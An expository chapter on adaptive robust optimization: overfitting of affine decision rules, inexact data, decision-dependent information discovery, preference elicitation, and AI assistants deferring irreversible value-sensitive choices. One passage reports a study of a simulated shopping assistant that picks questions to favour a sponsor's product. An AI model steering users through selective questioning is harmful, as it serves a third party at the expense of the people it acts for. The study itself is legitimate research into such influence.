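When forecast errors fell outside the uncertainty set, affine plans for the ammonia plant sometimes failed, while static plans never did. Zhu and Bertsimas (2025), in *Overfitting in Adaptive Robust Optimization*, explain how adjustability can cause such failures. A decision rule introduces uncertain data into constraints that had none, such as the requirement that a flow not be negative. A fixed flow that meets this requirement always will, but the solver checks a decision rule only inside the uncertainty set, so the flow it prescribes can become negative outside the set.

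The shop in the earlier example, which always orders what it sold in the previous period, has the same weakness. Its rule keeps the stock within limits by passing the variation in demand on to the orders. If the supplier can deliver at most 11 units and the shop sells 12, the shop will place an order that the supplier can't fill.

### A renewable-power example

Zhu and Bertsimas illustrate the problem with a plant that expects 2 units of renewable power in each of two periods. The supply in period t is 2 + uₜ. The plant divides the power between two uses, xₜ and yₜ, and earns 1 for each unit it uses. It can cover a shortage by buying grid power at 100 per unit. The uncertainty set is |u₁| + |u₂| ≤ 1, so the supply can be 1 unit below forecast in either period but not in both.

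A static plan can rely on only 1 unit in each period, which guarantees 2 in total. Now let the plant adjust to the supply in each period with the affine rule

xₜ = 1, yₜ = 1 + uₜ.

This uses all the available power, 4 + u₁ + u₂, so it guarantees 3.

If the first period's supply is 1.5 units below forecast, the rule sets y₁ to −0.5, a negative flow that the plant cannot carry out. The plant could still carry out the static plan by buying half a unit from the grid, but that would cost 50 and turn a profit of 2 into a loss of 48. A plan that remains workable outside the uncertainty set can therefore still be very expensive.

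The remedy is to use a larger uncertainty set for the constraints that must never fail. Zhu and Bertsimas require the flows to be nonnegative whenever |u₁| + |u₂| ≤ 2, and keep the original set for the limit on supply. An optimal rule is then

xₜ = yₜ = 1 + uₜ/2.

The total is still 2 + uₜ, so the guarantee remains 3. Neither flow can become negative, because that would require supply to fall more than 2 units below forecast, and supply can't be less than zero.

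More generally, they recommend that the set for a hard constraint contain every value the data can take. For a soft constraint, where the plant can make up for a violation at some cost, a smaller set that gives a high probability of success is enough.

### When the extra protection has a price

The repair does not worsen the objective value in this example because the new rule was already optimal for the original set. The two rules are tied, like the production policies in the previous section, so the solver could have returned either one.

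A small change to the example shows that protection can also reduce the guarantee. Suppose the plant must use at least m units in every period, as a reactor with a minimum load would, and can buy power to do so. Let its total use in period t be z + vuₜ. Two conditions limit the rule:

- Within the original set, the plant must not use more power than it has. At uₜ = −1 this means z − v ≤ 1.
- The minimum load must hold even with no supply at all. At uₜ = −2 this means z − 2v ≥ m.

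Together they give v ≤ 1 − m. The best choice of z is 1 + v, and the guarantee is then 2z − v = 2 + v. With the largest permissible v, this is 3 − m:

| Minimum load m | Guarantee if the load is protected only in the original set | Guarantee if it is protected down to zero supply | Coefficient v with full protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

With a minimum load of 1, full protection leaves no room for adjustment, and the plant is back to the static plan.

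### The comparison with overfitting

Zhu and Bertsimas compare these failures to overfitting in machine learning, where a flexible model matches its training data closely but predicts new data badly. The uncertainty set corresponds to the training data, and the rule's coefficients provide the flexibility. Regularization, a standard remedy for overfitting, keeps a model's coefficients small, and stronger robust guarantees can have the same effect.

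Consider a constraint a·y ≤ b with no unknown data of its own, and an affine rule y = z + Vu. Suppose the unknown numbers are independent, average zero and lie between −1 and 1. The constraint then holds with probability at least 1 − ε if

a·z + ρ‖V′a‖ ≤ b, where ρ = √(2 ln(1/ε)).

Here V′a is a vector showing how much the left-hand side of the constraint changes with each unknown number, and ‖V′a‖ is its length. ‖V′a‖ can be at most (b − a·z)/ρ, so a smaller ε leaves less room for adjustment. The table below gives the limits when the slack b − a·z is 1. The last column instead assumes that the unknown numbers are normally distributed with variance 1.

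| Permitted chance of violation | Limit on ‖V′a‖, any such distribution | Limit on ‖V′a‖, normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.78 |
| 1% | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| 0.1% | 0.27 | 0.32 |

As ε approaches zero, so do these limits, and Zhu and Bertsimas conclude that the rule becomes static. This is not true in general. If the data are bounded, a set of finite size covers every case, and in their own example the repaired rule keeps coefficients of ½ while guaranteeing nonnegative flows. A stronger guarantee can even lead to more adjustment. In the supply constraint xₜ + yₜ ≤ 2 + uₜ, the unknown uₜ also appears on the right-hand side, so the formula limits the difference between the total coefficient v and 1, and a stronger guarantee pushes v towards 1.

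The paper is a short workshop contribution with one constructed example. It shows that these failures can happen and how a larger set can prevent them, but it does not show how often they happen in practice or what prevention usually costs. The ammonia results provide some evidence from a realistic model, though only for one plant and stage-wise rules.

Results from radiotherapy suggest the opposite. *Adjustable robust treatment-length optimization in radiation therapy* (Ten Eikelder, Ajdari and colleagues, 2019) studied treatments that doctors can adjust once, after measuring how the patient responds. In one test with exact measurements, the researchers drew the patients' characteristics from a larger set than the one used for planning. The adjustable treatments still never exceeded the dose limit for healthy tissue, while the static ones performed poorly.

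The difference arises because an affine rule extends a straight line beyond the region where the solver checked it, while the doctors' rule calculates the best permissible dose from the measured values. Likewise, a plant manager who solved the problem again after seeing a supply of half a unit would use half a unit.

Zhu and Bertsimas advise testing policies on data from beyond the uncertainty set. Zhu and colleagues did this for the ammonia plant. They sized its equipment using 15 years of hourly weather data, then simulated the plant on another ten years. In the simulation, their designs met the reactor's minimum load, but designs from an existing method, which combines the hourly constraints before protecting them against uncertainty, did not.

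### Controlled deterioration

An earlier approach lets performance get worse outside the set, but only at a limited rate. Ben-Tal, Boyd and Nemirovski (2006), in *Extending Scope of Robust Optimization*, motivate it with a communication network. Building a network that is as fast during an exceptional event as on a normal day would be too expensive, but losing the extra traffic would be unacceptable. A reasonable design has short delays on normal days and longer, bounded delays during the event.

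They therefore treat the uncertainty set as the normal range of the data and require that, for all physically possible data,

violation of the constraint ≤ α × distance of the data from the normal range.

The number α is the constraint's global sensitivity. Inside the normal range the distance is zero, so the constraint must hold exactly, as usual. With α = 0 the constraint must hold for all possible data, and as α becomes very large, only the usual requirement inside the normal range remains.

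With fixed recourse and an affine rule, this condition on a linear constraint splits into two. The constraint must hold throughout the normal range, and its left-hand side must not rise faster than α in any direction the data can take out of that range. Both conditions are linear if the normal range is a box and distances are measured in a suitable way. The modeller can choose a different α for each constraint and each group of data, or let the solver choose the values, with a penalty on high ones.

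Adjustability can make a plan less sensitive by this measure. The shop with 1.5 units in stock expects to sell between 9 and 11 units per period. Suppose demand is 12 in every period and customers wait for missing units. If the shop orders 10 units each time, its shortage grows by 2 units per period and reaches 18.5 after ten periods. If it orders 10 units at first and then whatever customers asked for in the previous period, the shortage stays at half a unit. If demand in every period were one unit further above the expected range, the shortage after t periods would be t units larger with fixed orders but only 1 unit larger with the rule.

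Ben-Tal and colleagues also use sensitivities to stabilise a system indefinitely. Suppose a control rule covering a few dozen periods ensures that, if no further disturbances occur, the system ends at most half as far from its target as it began. Repeating the rule then reduces a deviation of 8 to at most 4, then at most 2, then at most 1.

A limited violation makes sense for delays or shortages but not for a flow that can't be negative. The method also assumes that data leaving the normal range can move arbitrarily far in the same direction. In the renewable-power example, setting α = 0 for the nonnegativity constraints would therefore rule out reducing the flows when supply falls, and the guarantee would drop to 2. The larger set does better because it excludes negative supply. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski had already noted that both the normal range and the sensitivity can vary between constraints,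 so their framework includes constraint-specific sets as a special case.

### Rules that use an estimate

In the models so far, the decision maker observes the data exactly, but real records are often wrong. *Adjustable Robust Optimization with Decision Rules Based on Inexact Revealed Data* (De Ruiter, Ben-Tal and colleagues, 2014) cites a study in which 65% of a company's inventory records were inaccurate. Companies also often measure demand by sales, which leaves out customers who found the shelf empty.

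Their model distinguishes the true data a from the estimate â. The decision rule can use only the estimate, so it has the form y = z + Vâ, but the constraints depend on the truth as well. The uncertainty set contains all pairs (a, â) for which

- a is in the original uncertainty set,
- â is in the set of possible estimates, usually the same set, and
- the error a − â is in a third set, such as a box.

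The rule must satisfy the constraints for every possible pair of true value and estimate. This pair takes the place of the unknown data, so the duality steps for affine rules still work, and the problem becomes only slightly larger. If the error is always zero, this is the ordinary adjustable problem. If one possible estimate is compatible with every true value, the guarantee is the same as for a static plan.

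The paper's small example can be read as follows. A workshop with 1 unit of capacity accepts x jobs. Each job needs 1 unit of standard work and a units of repairs, where a is between 0 and 1. The workshop can send an amount w of the repairs to a contractor, but no more than there are:

(1 + a)x − w ≤ 1 and w ≤ ax.

If the workshop fixes w in advance, w must be 0 because there may be no repairs, so it can accept only half a job. If it learns a exactly, it can send out all the repairs and accept a full job.

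Now suppose it has only an estimate â, which can be off by up to ρ. The rule that was optimal with exact data, w = âx, sends out more repairs than exist whenever the estimate is too high, however small the error. To be safe, the workshop can send out only (â − ρ)x, or nothing if â is below ρ. But the true value may also be as high as â + ρ, which leaves up to 2ρx of repairs in the workshop. The error therefore counts twice, and the workshop can accept 1/(1 + 2ρ) jobs:

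| Largest error ρ | Jobs accepted | Gain over the static plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 or more | 0.50 | 0 |

An error of 0.1 removes a third of the benefit of waiting. At ρ = 0.5, an estimate of 0.5 is compatible with every value from 0 to 1. The guarantee has to cover this uninformative estimate, even though other estimates would rule out some values.

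### Late and inexact demand figures

De Ruiter and colleagues tested the model on the earlier problem of three factories and one warehouse, at 20% demand uncertainty. Delay alone can make the problem impossible to solve:

| Latest period with an exact demand figure | Guaranteed cost |
|---|---|
| Current period | 44,199 |
| One period ago | 44,273 |
| Two periods ago | 44,582 |
| Three periods ago | No feasible plan |

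In the last case, production can't yet respond to the demand from three periods. At the seasonal peak, that demand can vary by nearly 1,800 units in total, more than the warehouse's limits allow.

Estimates can partly substitute for exact figures that have not yet arrived. The next table compares rules that use only exact figures with rules that also use estimates and allow for their errors. The last two columns show results from 100 simulated demand paths when the rule treated the estimates as exact. On the paper's error scale, 0% means the figure is exact, and at 20% an estimate of the current period's demand no longer improves the guarantee.

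| Estimated periods (later ones unknown, earlier ones exact) | Error level | Guaranteed cost, exact figures only | Guaranteed cost, with estimates | Paths below minimum stock if errors are ignored | Paths above maximum stock if errors are ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current period | 5% | 44,273 | 44,239 | 70% | 44% |
| Current period | 20% | 44,273 | 44,273 | 80% | 38% |
| One period ago | 5% | 44,582 | 44,438 | 12% | 11% |
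| Two periods ago | 5% | No feasible plan | 44,955 | 0% | 2% |
| One to eight periods ago | 1% | No feasible plan | 44,364 | 2% | 2% |

In the first two rows, trusting the estimate is much worse than ignoring it. A rule that treats the estimate as exact breaks the minimum stock limit in most of the simulated years, while a rule that ignores it never does. A rule designed for exact data can let the stock reach a limit, so a small error is enough to cross it. The percentages in the table count violations of any size, so they don't show how serious the shortages were. Ignoring the estimate gives up little, because even an exact figure for the current period would lower the guaranteed cost by only 74, or 0.2%.

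The estimates are most valuable in the last two rows, where no plan based only on exact figures is feasible.

More accurate information sometimes raised the average cost. Adding an estimate of current demand at an error level of 1% lowered the guaranteed cost from 44,273 to 44,207 but raised the average from 34,905 to 35,166. This happened because the solver minimises the worst-case cost first.

### Inexact measurements in radiotherapy

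In the radiotherapy study, the planner chooses the dose for the first ten sessions, then measures how sensitive the tumour and the healthy lung tissue are to large single doses. The remaining treatment consists of 20 to 30 sessions, depending on the result. The aim is to maximise the tumour's biologically effective dose, which accounts for how the radiation is divided between sessions, without exceeding a limit for the lung.

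Ten Eikelder and colleagues used data from 20 lung cancer patients and 200 simulated combinations of sensitivities. Their inexact measurement reduced the width of the range of possible sensitivities by two-thirds. The average tumour doses, in gray, were:

| Method | Exact measurement | Inexact measurement | Largest lung overdose, inexact measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static robust plan | 156.57 | 156.38 | 0% |
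| Static robust plan, re-planned robustly after the measurement | 160.14 | 158.76 | 0% |
| Adjustable robust plan | 161.40 | 159.46 | 0% |
| Re-planning that treats the measurement as exact | 161.44 | 161.03 | 1.49% |
| Sensitivities known from the start | 161.49 | 161.16 | 0% |

All three robust methods had the same worst-case tumour dose, 116.19, so adjusting the treatment improved only the average. The adjustable plan achieved 98% of the improvement that full knowledge would bring over the static plan when measurements were exact, and 64% when they were inexact.

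Planning for uncertainty in advance had no advantage over simple re-planning when measurements were exact. When they were inexact, re-planning that treated them as exact gave the tumour a higher average dose but sometimes exceeded the lung dose limit. These overdoses were small, partly because the treatment had many low-dose sessions. In another test, where measurements stayed poor until late in the treatment, overdoses could exceed 10% when the measurement took place around session 29.

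## Choosing which information to obtain before deciding

In the models so far, the timing of information is fixed in advance. Demand figures arrive at the end of each period, and the doctors in the radiotherapy study take their measurement after ten sessions. In many problems, however, the decision maker has to choose what to find out and pay for it. In two examples from *Robust Optimization with Decision-Dependent Information Discovery* (Vayanos, Georghiou and Yu, 2020), a firm learns what a research project will return only by carrying it out, and an oil company learns how much a reservoir holds only by building a platform and drilling.

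Their model adds a yes-or-no variable wᵢ for each unknown number uᵢ. If wᵢ = 1, the decision maker observes uᵢ before choosing the wait-and-see decisions y. If wᵢ = 0, y must be the same whatever uᵢ turns out to be. Non-anticipativity therefore depends on w, because the responses to two realizations may differ only if at least one observed number differs. The problem is

min over x and w, max over ū in U, min over y, max over u in U(w, ū) of the total cost,

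where U(w, ū) contains every u in U that agrees with ū on the observed numbers. The formula describes four moves:

1. The decision maker chooses x and decides what to observe.
2. An adversary picks values ū for all the unknown numbers.
3. The decision maker sees only the values they chose to observe, and picks a y that satisfies the constraints for everything still possible.
4. The adversary may change the unobserved values, as long as the result stays in the uncertainty set.

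If the decision maker observes everything, the adversary has no choice left at the fourth move, and the problem is the ordinary adjustable problem. If the decision maker observes nothing, it is the static problem. Constraints on w can limit the number of observations or allow one observation only if another is also made.

### Checking roads for an ambulance

Suppose the ambulance from the earlier example can use road A, B or C, which normally take 20, 22 and 26 minutes. Roadworks can again add delays totalling at most 12 minutes. The dispatcher has to check the delay on each road separately.

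Without any checks, road A is the best choice and can take 32 minutes. If the dispatcher checks road A and finds a delay of a minutes, road A takes 20 + a minutes and road B takes at most 22 + (12 − a). The smaller of these is largest when a = 7, so the guarantee is 27 minutes. The other cases work in the same way:

| Roads checked | Guaranteed time (minutes) |
|---|---|
| None | 32 |
| C | 29 |
| A or B | 27 |
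| Any two | 26⅔ |
| All three | 26⅔ |

Checking A or B first improves the guarantee by 5 minutes, but checking C first improves it by only 3. A second check improves it by another 20 seconds, and a third adds nothing. If each check delayed the departure by a minute, the dispatcher should check A or B and then stop.

Chen, German and colleagues (2026), in *Robust decision-dependent information discovery is harder than robust optimization*, derive a formula for problems like this, where the decision maker picks a single item. To make every road take at least z minutes, the adversary must put a separate delay on each checked road. A single reserve of delay is enough to threaten all the unchecked roads, because the ambulance will use only one of them. If cᵢ is the normal time on road i, the total delay needed is

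the sum of (z − cᵢ) over the checked roads + the largest (z − cᵢ) among the unchecked roads,

counting negative terms as zero. The guarantee is the largest z for which this total is at most 12. When only one road remains unchecked, the reserve has to cover that road alone, so checking it changes nothing.

Chen and colleagues prove that choosing what to observe becomes NP-complete if the decision maker must pick two items instead of one, even though 100 items form only 4,950 pairs. The guarantee for a given list of observations is still easy to compute, but there can be an enormous number of lists. Without observations, the same problem with a budget set is no harder than the version with known costs. With observations, a fast algorithm exists if every cost can rise by the same maximum amount, however many items the decision maker must pick. *The robust selection problem with information discovery*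 (2025) studies a related version with a discrete uncertainty set. It also finds fast algorithms for special cases and shows that the general problem is hard.

### Preparing plans before the observations

Vayanos, Georghiou and Yu approximate the general problem with K-adaptability. Unlike in the earlier version, the plan the decision maker finally uses must work for every value the unobserved data could still take.

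To compute the plans, the method assigns each plan its own worst case and requires these cases to agree on the observed values. This removes the last maximisation and leaves a min-max-min problem over a larger uncertainty set. If only the objective is uncertain and all decisions are yes or no, the result is a mixed-integer linear program of moderate size. With uncertain constraints, the program grows exponentially with K.

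An earlier method divided the range of each unknown number at fixed breakpoints, which works badly if the breakpoints are in the wrong places. In one small example, two unknown numbers lie between −1 and 1, and each has a yes-or-no decision that must switch at 0.001. Four prepared plans, one for each combination of the two decisions, solve the problem exactly. With equally spaced breakpoints, the earlier method needs 2,000 intervals for each number, which produces a program with more than 80 million yes-or-no variables.

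The two methods also competed on random problems of two kinds. In the first, a buyer with a limited budget opens some boxes and keeps the best one. The values of the boxes depend on four shared risk factors, so an opened box also reveals something about the others. In the second, a firm can start research projects this year, which reveals their costs and returns, or next year, when it receives only 80% of the return. The table shows the average increase in the guaranteed value over a static plan:

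| Problem | Prepared plans | Fixed breakpoints |
|---|---|---|
| 10 boxes | 177% with K = 3, in under 1 second | 164% in 24 seconds |
| 50 boxes | 126% with K = 5, in 8 seconds | 109% in 7,028 seconds |
| 10 projects | 57% with K = 5, in 103 seconds | 35% in 810 seconds |
| 25 projects | 45% with K = 4, at the two-hour limit | 14% at the two-hour limit |

Most of the gain comes from the first few plans. With 50 boxes, two plans raise the guaranteed value by 87%. The project problems, which have uncertain constraints, are much harder. With 25 projects, the method ran out of time before it could use more than four plans.

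*Exact and Approximate Schemes for Robust Optimization Problems* (2022) made the approach faster and added an exact decomposition method. According to Chen and colleagues, its case study was about collecting medicine crates at a Dutch hospital.

### Preferences as the unknown data

The unknown data can also be a person's preferences. In their last test, Vayanos, Georghiou and Yu considered a committee that must choose one of 20 policies for allocating donor kidneys in the United States. A simulator predicted 22 outcomes of each policy, such as the number of transplants by age group. The committee's weights on these outcomes are unknown, but an analyst can ask the committee to rate a few policies from 0 to 1 before recommending one. Setting wᵢ = 1 means asking the committee to rate policy i.

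The aim was to minimise worst-case regret, scaled so that 1 is the regret without any questions and 0 is the regret after asking about every policy. Eight questions reduced worst-case regret from 1 to 0.40 when the ratings were exact, and from 1.32 to 0.90 when rating errors could total 0.1.

In *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020) use questions that are easier to answer, each asking a person to choose between two options. An option with attributes x has utility p·x, where p is the person's unknown list of weights. At first, p can be anywhere in an uncertainty set, such as all nonnegative weights that add up to 1. If the person prefers option a to option b, then p·(xₐ − x_b) ≥ 0, which rules out the weights that would make b better. After the last answer, the analyst recommends the option with the best worst-case utility or the least worst-case regret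 over the remaining weights.

Suppose an agency can choose among three policies:

| Policy | Effectiveness | Fairness | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10p |
| B | 0 | 10 | 10 − 10p |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Here p is the weight on effectiveness, and the weight on fairness is 1 − p. Without any questions, policy C is the safest choice. It guarantees a utility of 4, and its regret is at most 6. The analyst can ask one question:

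| Question | Answer | Possible p | Recommendation | Worst-case utility | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B? | A | 0.5 to 1 | A | 5 | 0 |
| A or B? | B | 0 to 0.5 | B | 5 | 0 |
| A or C? | A | 0.4 to 1 | A | 4 | 2 |
| A or C? | C | 0 to 0.4 | B | 6 | 0 |

Asking about A and B is best by both criteria, since it guarantees a utility of 5 and leaves no regret. Asking about A and C guarantees only 4, no more than asking nothing, although it reduces the worst-case regret to 2. In the last row, the agency says it prefers C to A, and the analyst recommends B. This is because an agency that prefers C to A must put a weight of at least 0.6 on fairness, and at those weights B is better than both A and C.

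Now suppose the agency could use policy A in half its districts and B in the other half, and that this mixture scores 5 on both measures. The mixture guarantees a utility of 5 without any questions. Vayanos, Ye and colleagues prove more generally that no list of questions can improve the worst-case utility if the possible recommendations form a convex set. This follows from the minimax theorem, which also explains why waiting gains nothing when only the objective is uncertain. Questions can still reduce regret. The mixture has a regret of 5 if the agency cares about only one of the two measures, and asking about A and B removes that regret.

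The criterion therefore affects which questions are worth asking. In tests on random data, questions chosen to maximise worst-case utility gave an average guaranteed utility of 0.84 (1 is best) and a worst-case regret of 0.58 (0 is best). Questions chosen to minimise regret gave a utility of 0.75 and a regret of 0.53.

An analyst can achieve low regret without knowing the person's weights. If the agency prefers A to B, A is certain to be the best of the three policies, but p could still be anything from 0.5 to 1. If a fourth policy then becomes available, with scores of 9 for effectiveness and 5 for fairness, it is better than A when p is below 5/6, so the agency's earlier answer is no longer enough to determine the best policy. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization* (2026), which concerns heart transplants, estimates the weights themselves so that the preferences of several people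 can be combined and reused when the available policies change.

### Inconsistent answers

People sometimes choose the option they like less, especially when two options are almost equally good. Vayanos, Ye and colleagues allow for this by weakening each cut. If the person prefers a to b in question k, the analyst concludes only that

p·(xₐ − x_b) ≥ −εₖ,

where the errors εₖ are nonnegative and add up to at most Γ over all the questions.

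In the three-policy example with Γ = 1, if the answer is A over B, then 10p − (10 − 10p) ≥ −1, so the lower bound on p is 0.45 instead of 0.5. Policy A then guarantees 4.5, with a regret of at most 1. With Γ = 2, p can be as low as 0.4. Asking the question no longer improves the guaranteed utility, because policy C gives 4 without it, but asking still reduces the worst-case regret from 6 to 2.

Under this model, a person can give a wrong answer only when the difference in utility is small. An earlier method by Dimitris Bertsimas and Allison O'Hair instead limits the number of wrong answers, so it also protects against people choosing an option they strongly dislike. Vayanos, Ye and colleagues consider that too conservative. For normally distributed errors, they suggest making Γ proportional to the square root of the number of questions.

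### Asking all the questions at once or in turn

The questions on a paper questionnaire have to be fixed in advance, and researchers who want to compare people's answers may need to ask everyone the same questions. Otherwise, each question can depend on the answers so far. With a single unknown weight p, three questions fixed in advance divide its range into at most four parts. If each question is chosen after the previous answer, and suitable pairs of options exist, each can halve the remaining range, so three questions can narrow it to an eighth of its original size.

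When the analyst fixes K questions in advance, there are 2ᴷ possible patterns of answers, and the model needs a recommendation for each. Vayanos, Ye and colleagues solve the model with a form of column-and-constraint generation that adds the worst answer patterns one at a time. With ten questions, the method took more than two hours on average, even with a shortcut that keeps the questions already chosen and adds one more.

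When questions are asked one at a time, computing the best sequence is even harder. The method therefore chooses each question as if it were the last, which takes less than a second. This shortcut can miss questions that are useful only in combination.

The table shows the guaranteed utility in tests on random data, scaled so that 0 is the guarantee without questions and 1 is the guarantee when the weights are known. The last column gives the best result at each length from four published methods, most of which are designed to shrink the set of possible weights without regard to the recommendation that will follow.

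| Questions | At once, optimized | At once, random | In turn, optimized | In turn, random | In turn, best of four other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.87 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.91 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

Two optimized questions, with the second chosen after the first is answered, achieve almost as much as six fixed in advance, which reach 0.75. Some of the difference may arise because the figures for fixed questions cover every possible pattern of answers, while those for sequential questions are the worst results among 50 simulated people.

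The other four methods sometimes do worse with more questions. A question can remove a large part of the set of weights and still leave the same doubt about which option to recommend.

### Choosing a housing policy

Vayanos, Ye and colleagues developed the method with the Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority in mind. More than 66,000 people in the area were homeless on any given night, and fewer than 23,000 housing units had become available in the past year. The agency's policy-makers could compare two ways of allocating the units but found it hard to say exactly how much each goal mattered to them.

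For the test, the researchers created 25 policies. Each is a small decision tree that uses a person's survey answers to set their chances of receiving permanent housing with support, short-term help with rent, or services only. To obtain a varied list, the researchers drew random weights for each policy and computed a tree that was best for those weights. Every policy has 17 attributes:

- one for effectiveness, based on how many people would still be housed after a year;
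- two for how easy the tree is to understand;
- 14 for fairness, such as the results for each racial group, age group and gender.

The researchers estimated the outcomes from the records of 22,165 single adults in 16 regions.

One method chooses questions for policy-makers to minimise worst-case regret. When all the questions were fixed in advance, a single optimised question did better than ten random ones did on average. When the questions were asked one at a time, the method had a lower worst-case regret than random questions and four published methods. After seven questions, it recommended the best of 25 policies to all 50 simulated policy-makers if their answers were consistent. If they made errors, the recommended policy was always among their top six.

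The method also worked when the researchers misjudged the size of the errors. In the worst case, this misjudgment changed the recommended policy's rank by an average of 2.4 places when the questions were fixed in advance, and by half a place when they were chosen one at a time.

The simulated policy-makers had preferences that fit the model, with a fixed weight for each attribute and small errors. Real people may not behave like this. *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm* (2023) describes an experiment and an interface for using the method with people, who compare ways of prioritising COVID-19 patients.

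### Skipped questions and biased questions

People may also refuse to answer or give up early, particularly when the options have many attributes. *High-dimensional Regret Minimization* (2025) presents a method that assumes only a few attributes matter to each person and identifies them during questioning. The person can skip questions or stop at any time. In experiments, the method achieved low regret with substantially less interaction, and a user study supported its practical use.

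Whoever chooses the questions can also influence the decision without making a false recommendation. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) tests this with a simulated shopping assistant that asks which of two product features matters more to the buyer. The assistant computes the worst-case regret of each choice, including buying nothing, over all feature weights consistent with the answer. It certifies the choice with the lowest worst-case regret only if that regret is at most 0.05.

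Neutral questions led to a certificate in 34 of 40 cases, but questions targeted to favour a sponsor did so in only 16. The sponsor's product was the best choice in 16 of the 40 cases, and a targeted question was enough to certify it in only four of those. In the 24 cases where the targeted question didn't lead to a certificate, the assistant asked a second, neutral question. The average regret after this was 0.0008, the same as if it had asked the neutral question first.

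## Deferring value-sensitive choices in AI systems

An AI system that acts for someone may know exactly what its actions will do and still not know which result that person prefers. The housing agency's analyst faced the same difficulty in the previous section. One response is to take only the steps that are acceptable under every plausible reading of the person's values, and to defer the other choices until the person clarifies those values.

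This can be written as an adjustable robust problem. Let Θ be the set of candidate values. Each θ in Θ is one possible account of what the person cares about, and r(x, y; θ) is how good the result would be on that account. The first steps x are here-and-now decisions and the later steps y are wait-and-see decisions. The problem is

max over x in X₀, min over θ in Θ, max over y in Y(x) of r(x, y; θ),

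less the cost of waiting. The maximum and minimum have changed places since the earlier sections because r measures a benefit instead of a cost.

X₀ contains the first steps that leave the person no worse off than doing nothing, whichever θ is correct. Y(x) contains the later steps that are still possible after x. Both sets matter because a harmless first step can still rule out a later choice that the person would have wanted. If the person's answer only narrows Θ, non-anticipativity requires the same later step y for all the values that fit the answer.

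### Tidying an archive

Suppose an assistant has to tidy a digital archive that holds many old versions of documents. Indexing the archive and backing up the current versions is worth 4 to the owner in any case. The assistant doesn't know whether to delete the old versions. If the owner cares about space, deleting them adds 6 and keeping them adds nothing. If the owner cares about provenance (the record of where each document came from and how it changed), deleting them costs 20 and keeping them adds 6. The totals are:

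| Plan | If space matters | If provenance matters | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 10 | −16 | −16 |
| Keep | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| Delete with probability 3/16 | 5.125 on average | 5.125 on average | 5.125 on average |
| Ask, then choose | 10 | 10 | 10, less the cost of delay |

Indexing and backup are acceptable under both values, so the assistant can start on them at once. If it has to decide what to do with the old versions without asking, the highest payoff it can guarantee is 4, or 5.125 if it may randomise. Waiting for the answer guarantees 10 before accounting for the delay, so waiting is worthwhile if the delay reduces the payoff by less than 6, or by less than 4.875 if the assistant could randomise instead.

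Waiting guarantees less if the owner may care about both things to some degree. Let q be the weight on provenance, anywhere from 0 to 1. Deleting then gives 10 − 26q and keeping gives 4 + 6q. An assistant that learns q picks the better of the two, but at q = 3/16 both give 5.125, so learning q doesn't help. Waiting therefore guarantees only 5.125, the same as the lottery guarantees without asking.

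The constraint-wise theorem predicts this, and the mixture of policies in the previous section was a similar case. The assistant doesn't need a lottery if it can delete some of the old versions and the effects are proportional. Deleting 3/16 of them gives 5.125 for certain, whatever q is.

So uncertainty about values is not in itself a worst-case reason to wait. With all mixtures possible, the value of waiting depends on what the assistant can do and on how one judges the result:

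| Criterion, with every mixture possible | Best commitment | Waiting, before the cost of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed result, all or nothing | 4 | 5.125 |
| Guaranteed result, lottery or partial deletion allowed | 5.125 | 5.125 |
| Worst-case regret, lottery or partial deletion allowed | 4.875 | 0 |
| Average result, q uniformly distributed | 7 | 7.56 |

In the first row, waiting gains 1.125 because the choice is indivisible. As in the three-policy example, regret gives a stronger reason to ask than the guarantee does. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) compared the two criteria for automated planners that ask about unknown rewards. Plans that minimised worst-case regret had much lower actual regret than plans that maximised the worst-case result.

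Waiting can also matter when a person's values determine what is permissible. Suppose the owner requires the assistant to delete at least a share (1 − q)/2 of the old versions, but no more than 1 − q. No fixed plan or lottery can meet both requirements for every q, because it would have to delete at least half of the versions in case q = 0 and none in case q = 1. An assistant that learns q first can meet both by deleting (1 − q)/2. The theorem doesn't apply here because the same q appears in two constraints, even though all mixtures are possible and the files are divisible.

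### Irreversible choices

In the archive example, timing matters only because deletion is permanent. If the assistant could restore the files with no loss or effort, it could delete them immediately and bring them back if the owner objected.

Economists studied this kind of problem in the 1970s. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered how much wild land to develop before anyone knows what preserving it will be worth. Claude Henry independently reached similar results the same year. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, summarise the two papers as establishing that, if benefits are linear or the choice is all or nothing, the possibility of learning more is a reason to delay an irreversible investment, even when waiting has a cost.

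Unlike the robust guarantee, this argument uses probabilities. Suppose the owner cares either about space or about provenance, and the probability that it is provenance is π. Asking takes time, which reduces the payoff by 1. An assistant that doesn't consider asking compares an expected payoff of 10 − 26π for deleting with 4 + 6π for keeping, and deletes whenever π is below 18.75%. An assistant that considers asking compares deleting with 10 − 1 = 9 for waiting, and deletes at once only when π is below 1/26, or about 3.8%. Between these two thresholds, the only reason not to delete immediately is that the assistant can ask first.

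The benefit of this later information is called quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) precisely distinguishes this value from the net gain from delay. With π = 10%, deleting the files without asking is worth 7.4 on average, whether the assistant does it now or later. If the assistant keeps them for now, learning the owner's values raises the average to 10, so the information is worth 2.6. If the delay reduces the payoff by 1, the net gain from postponing is 1.6. If it reduces the payoff by 3, the information is still worth 2.6, but the assistant should delete the files immediately.

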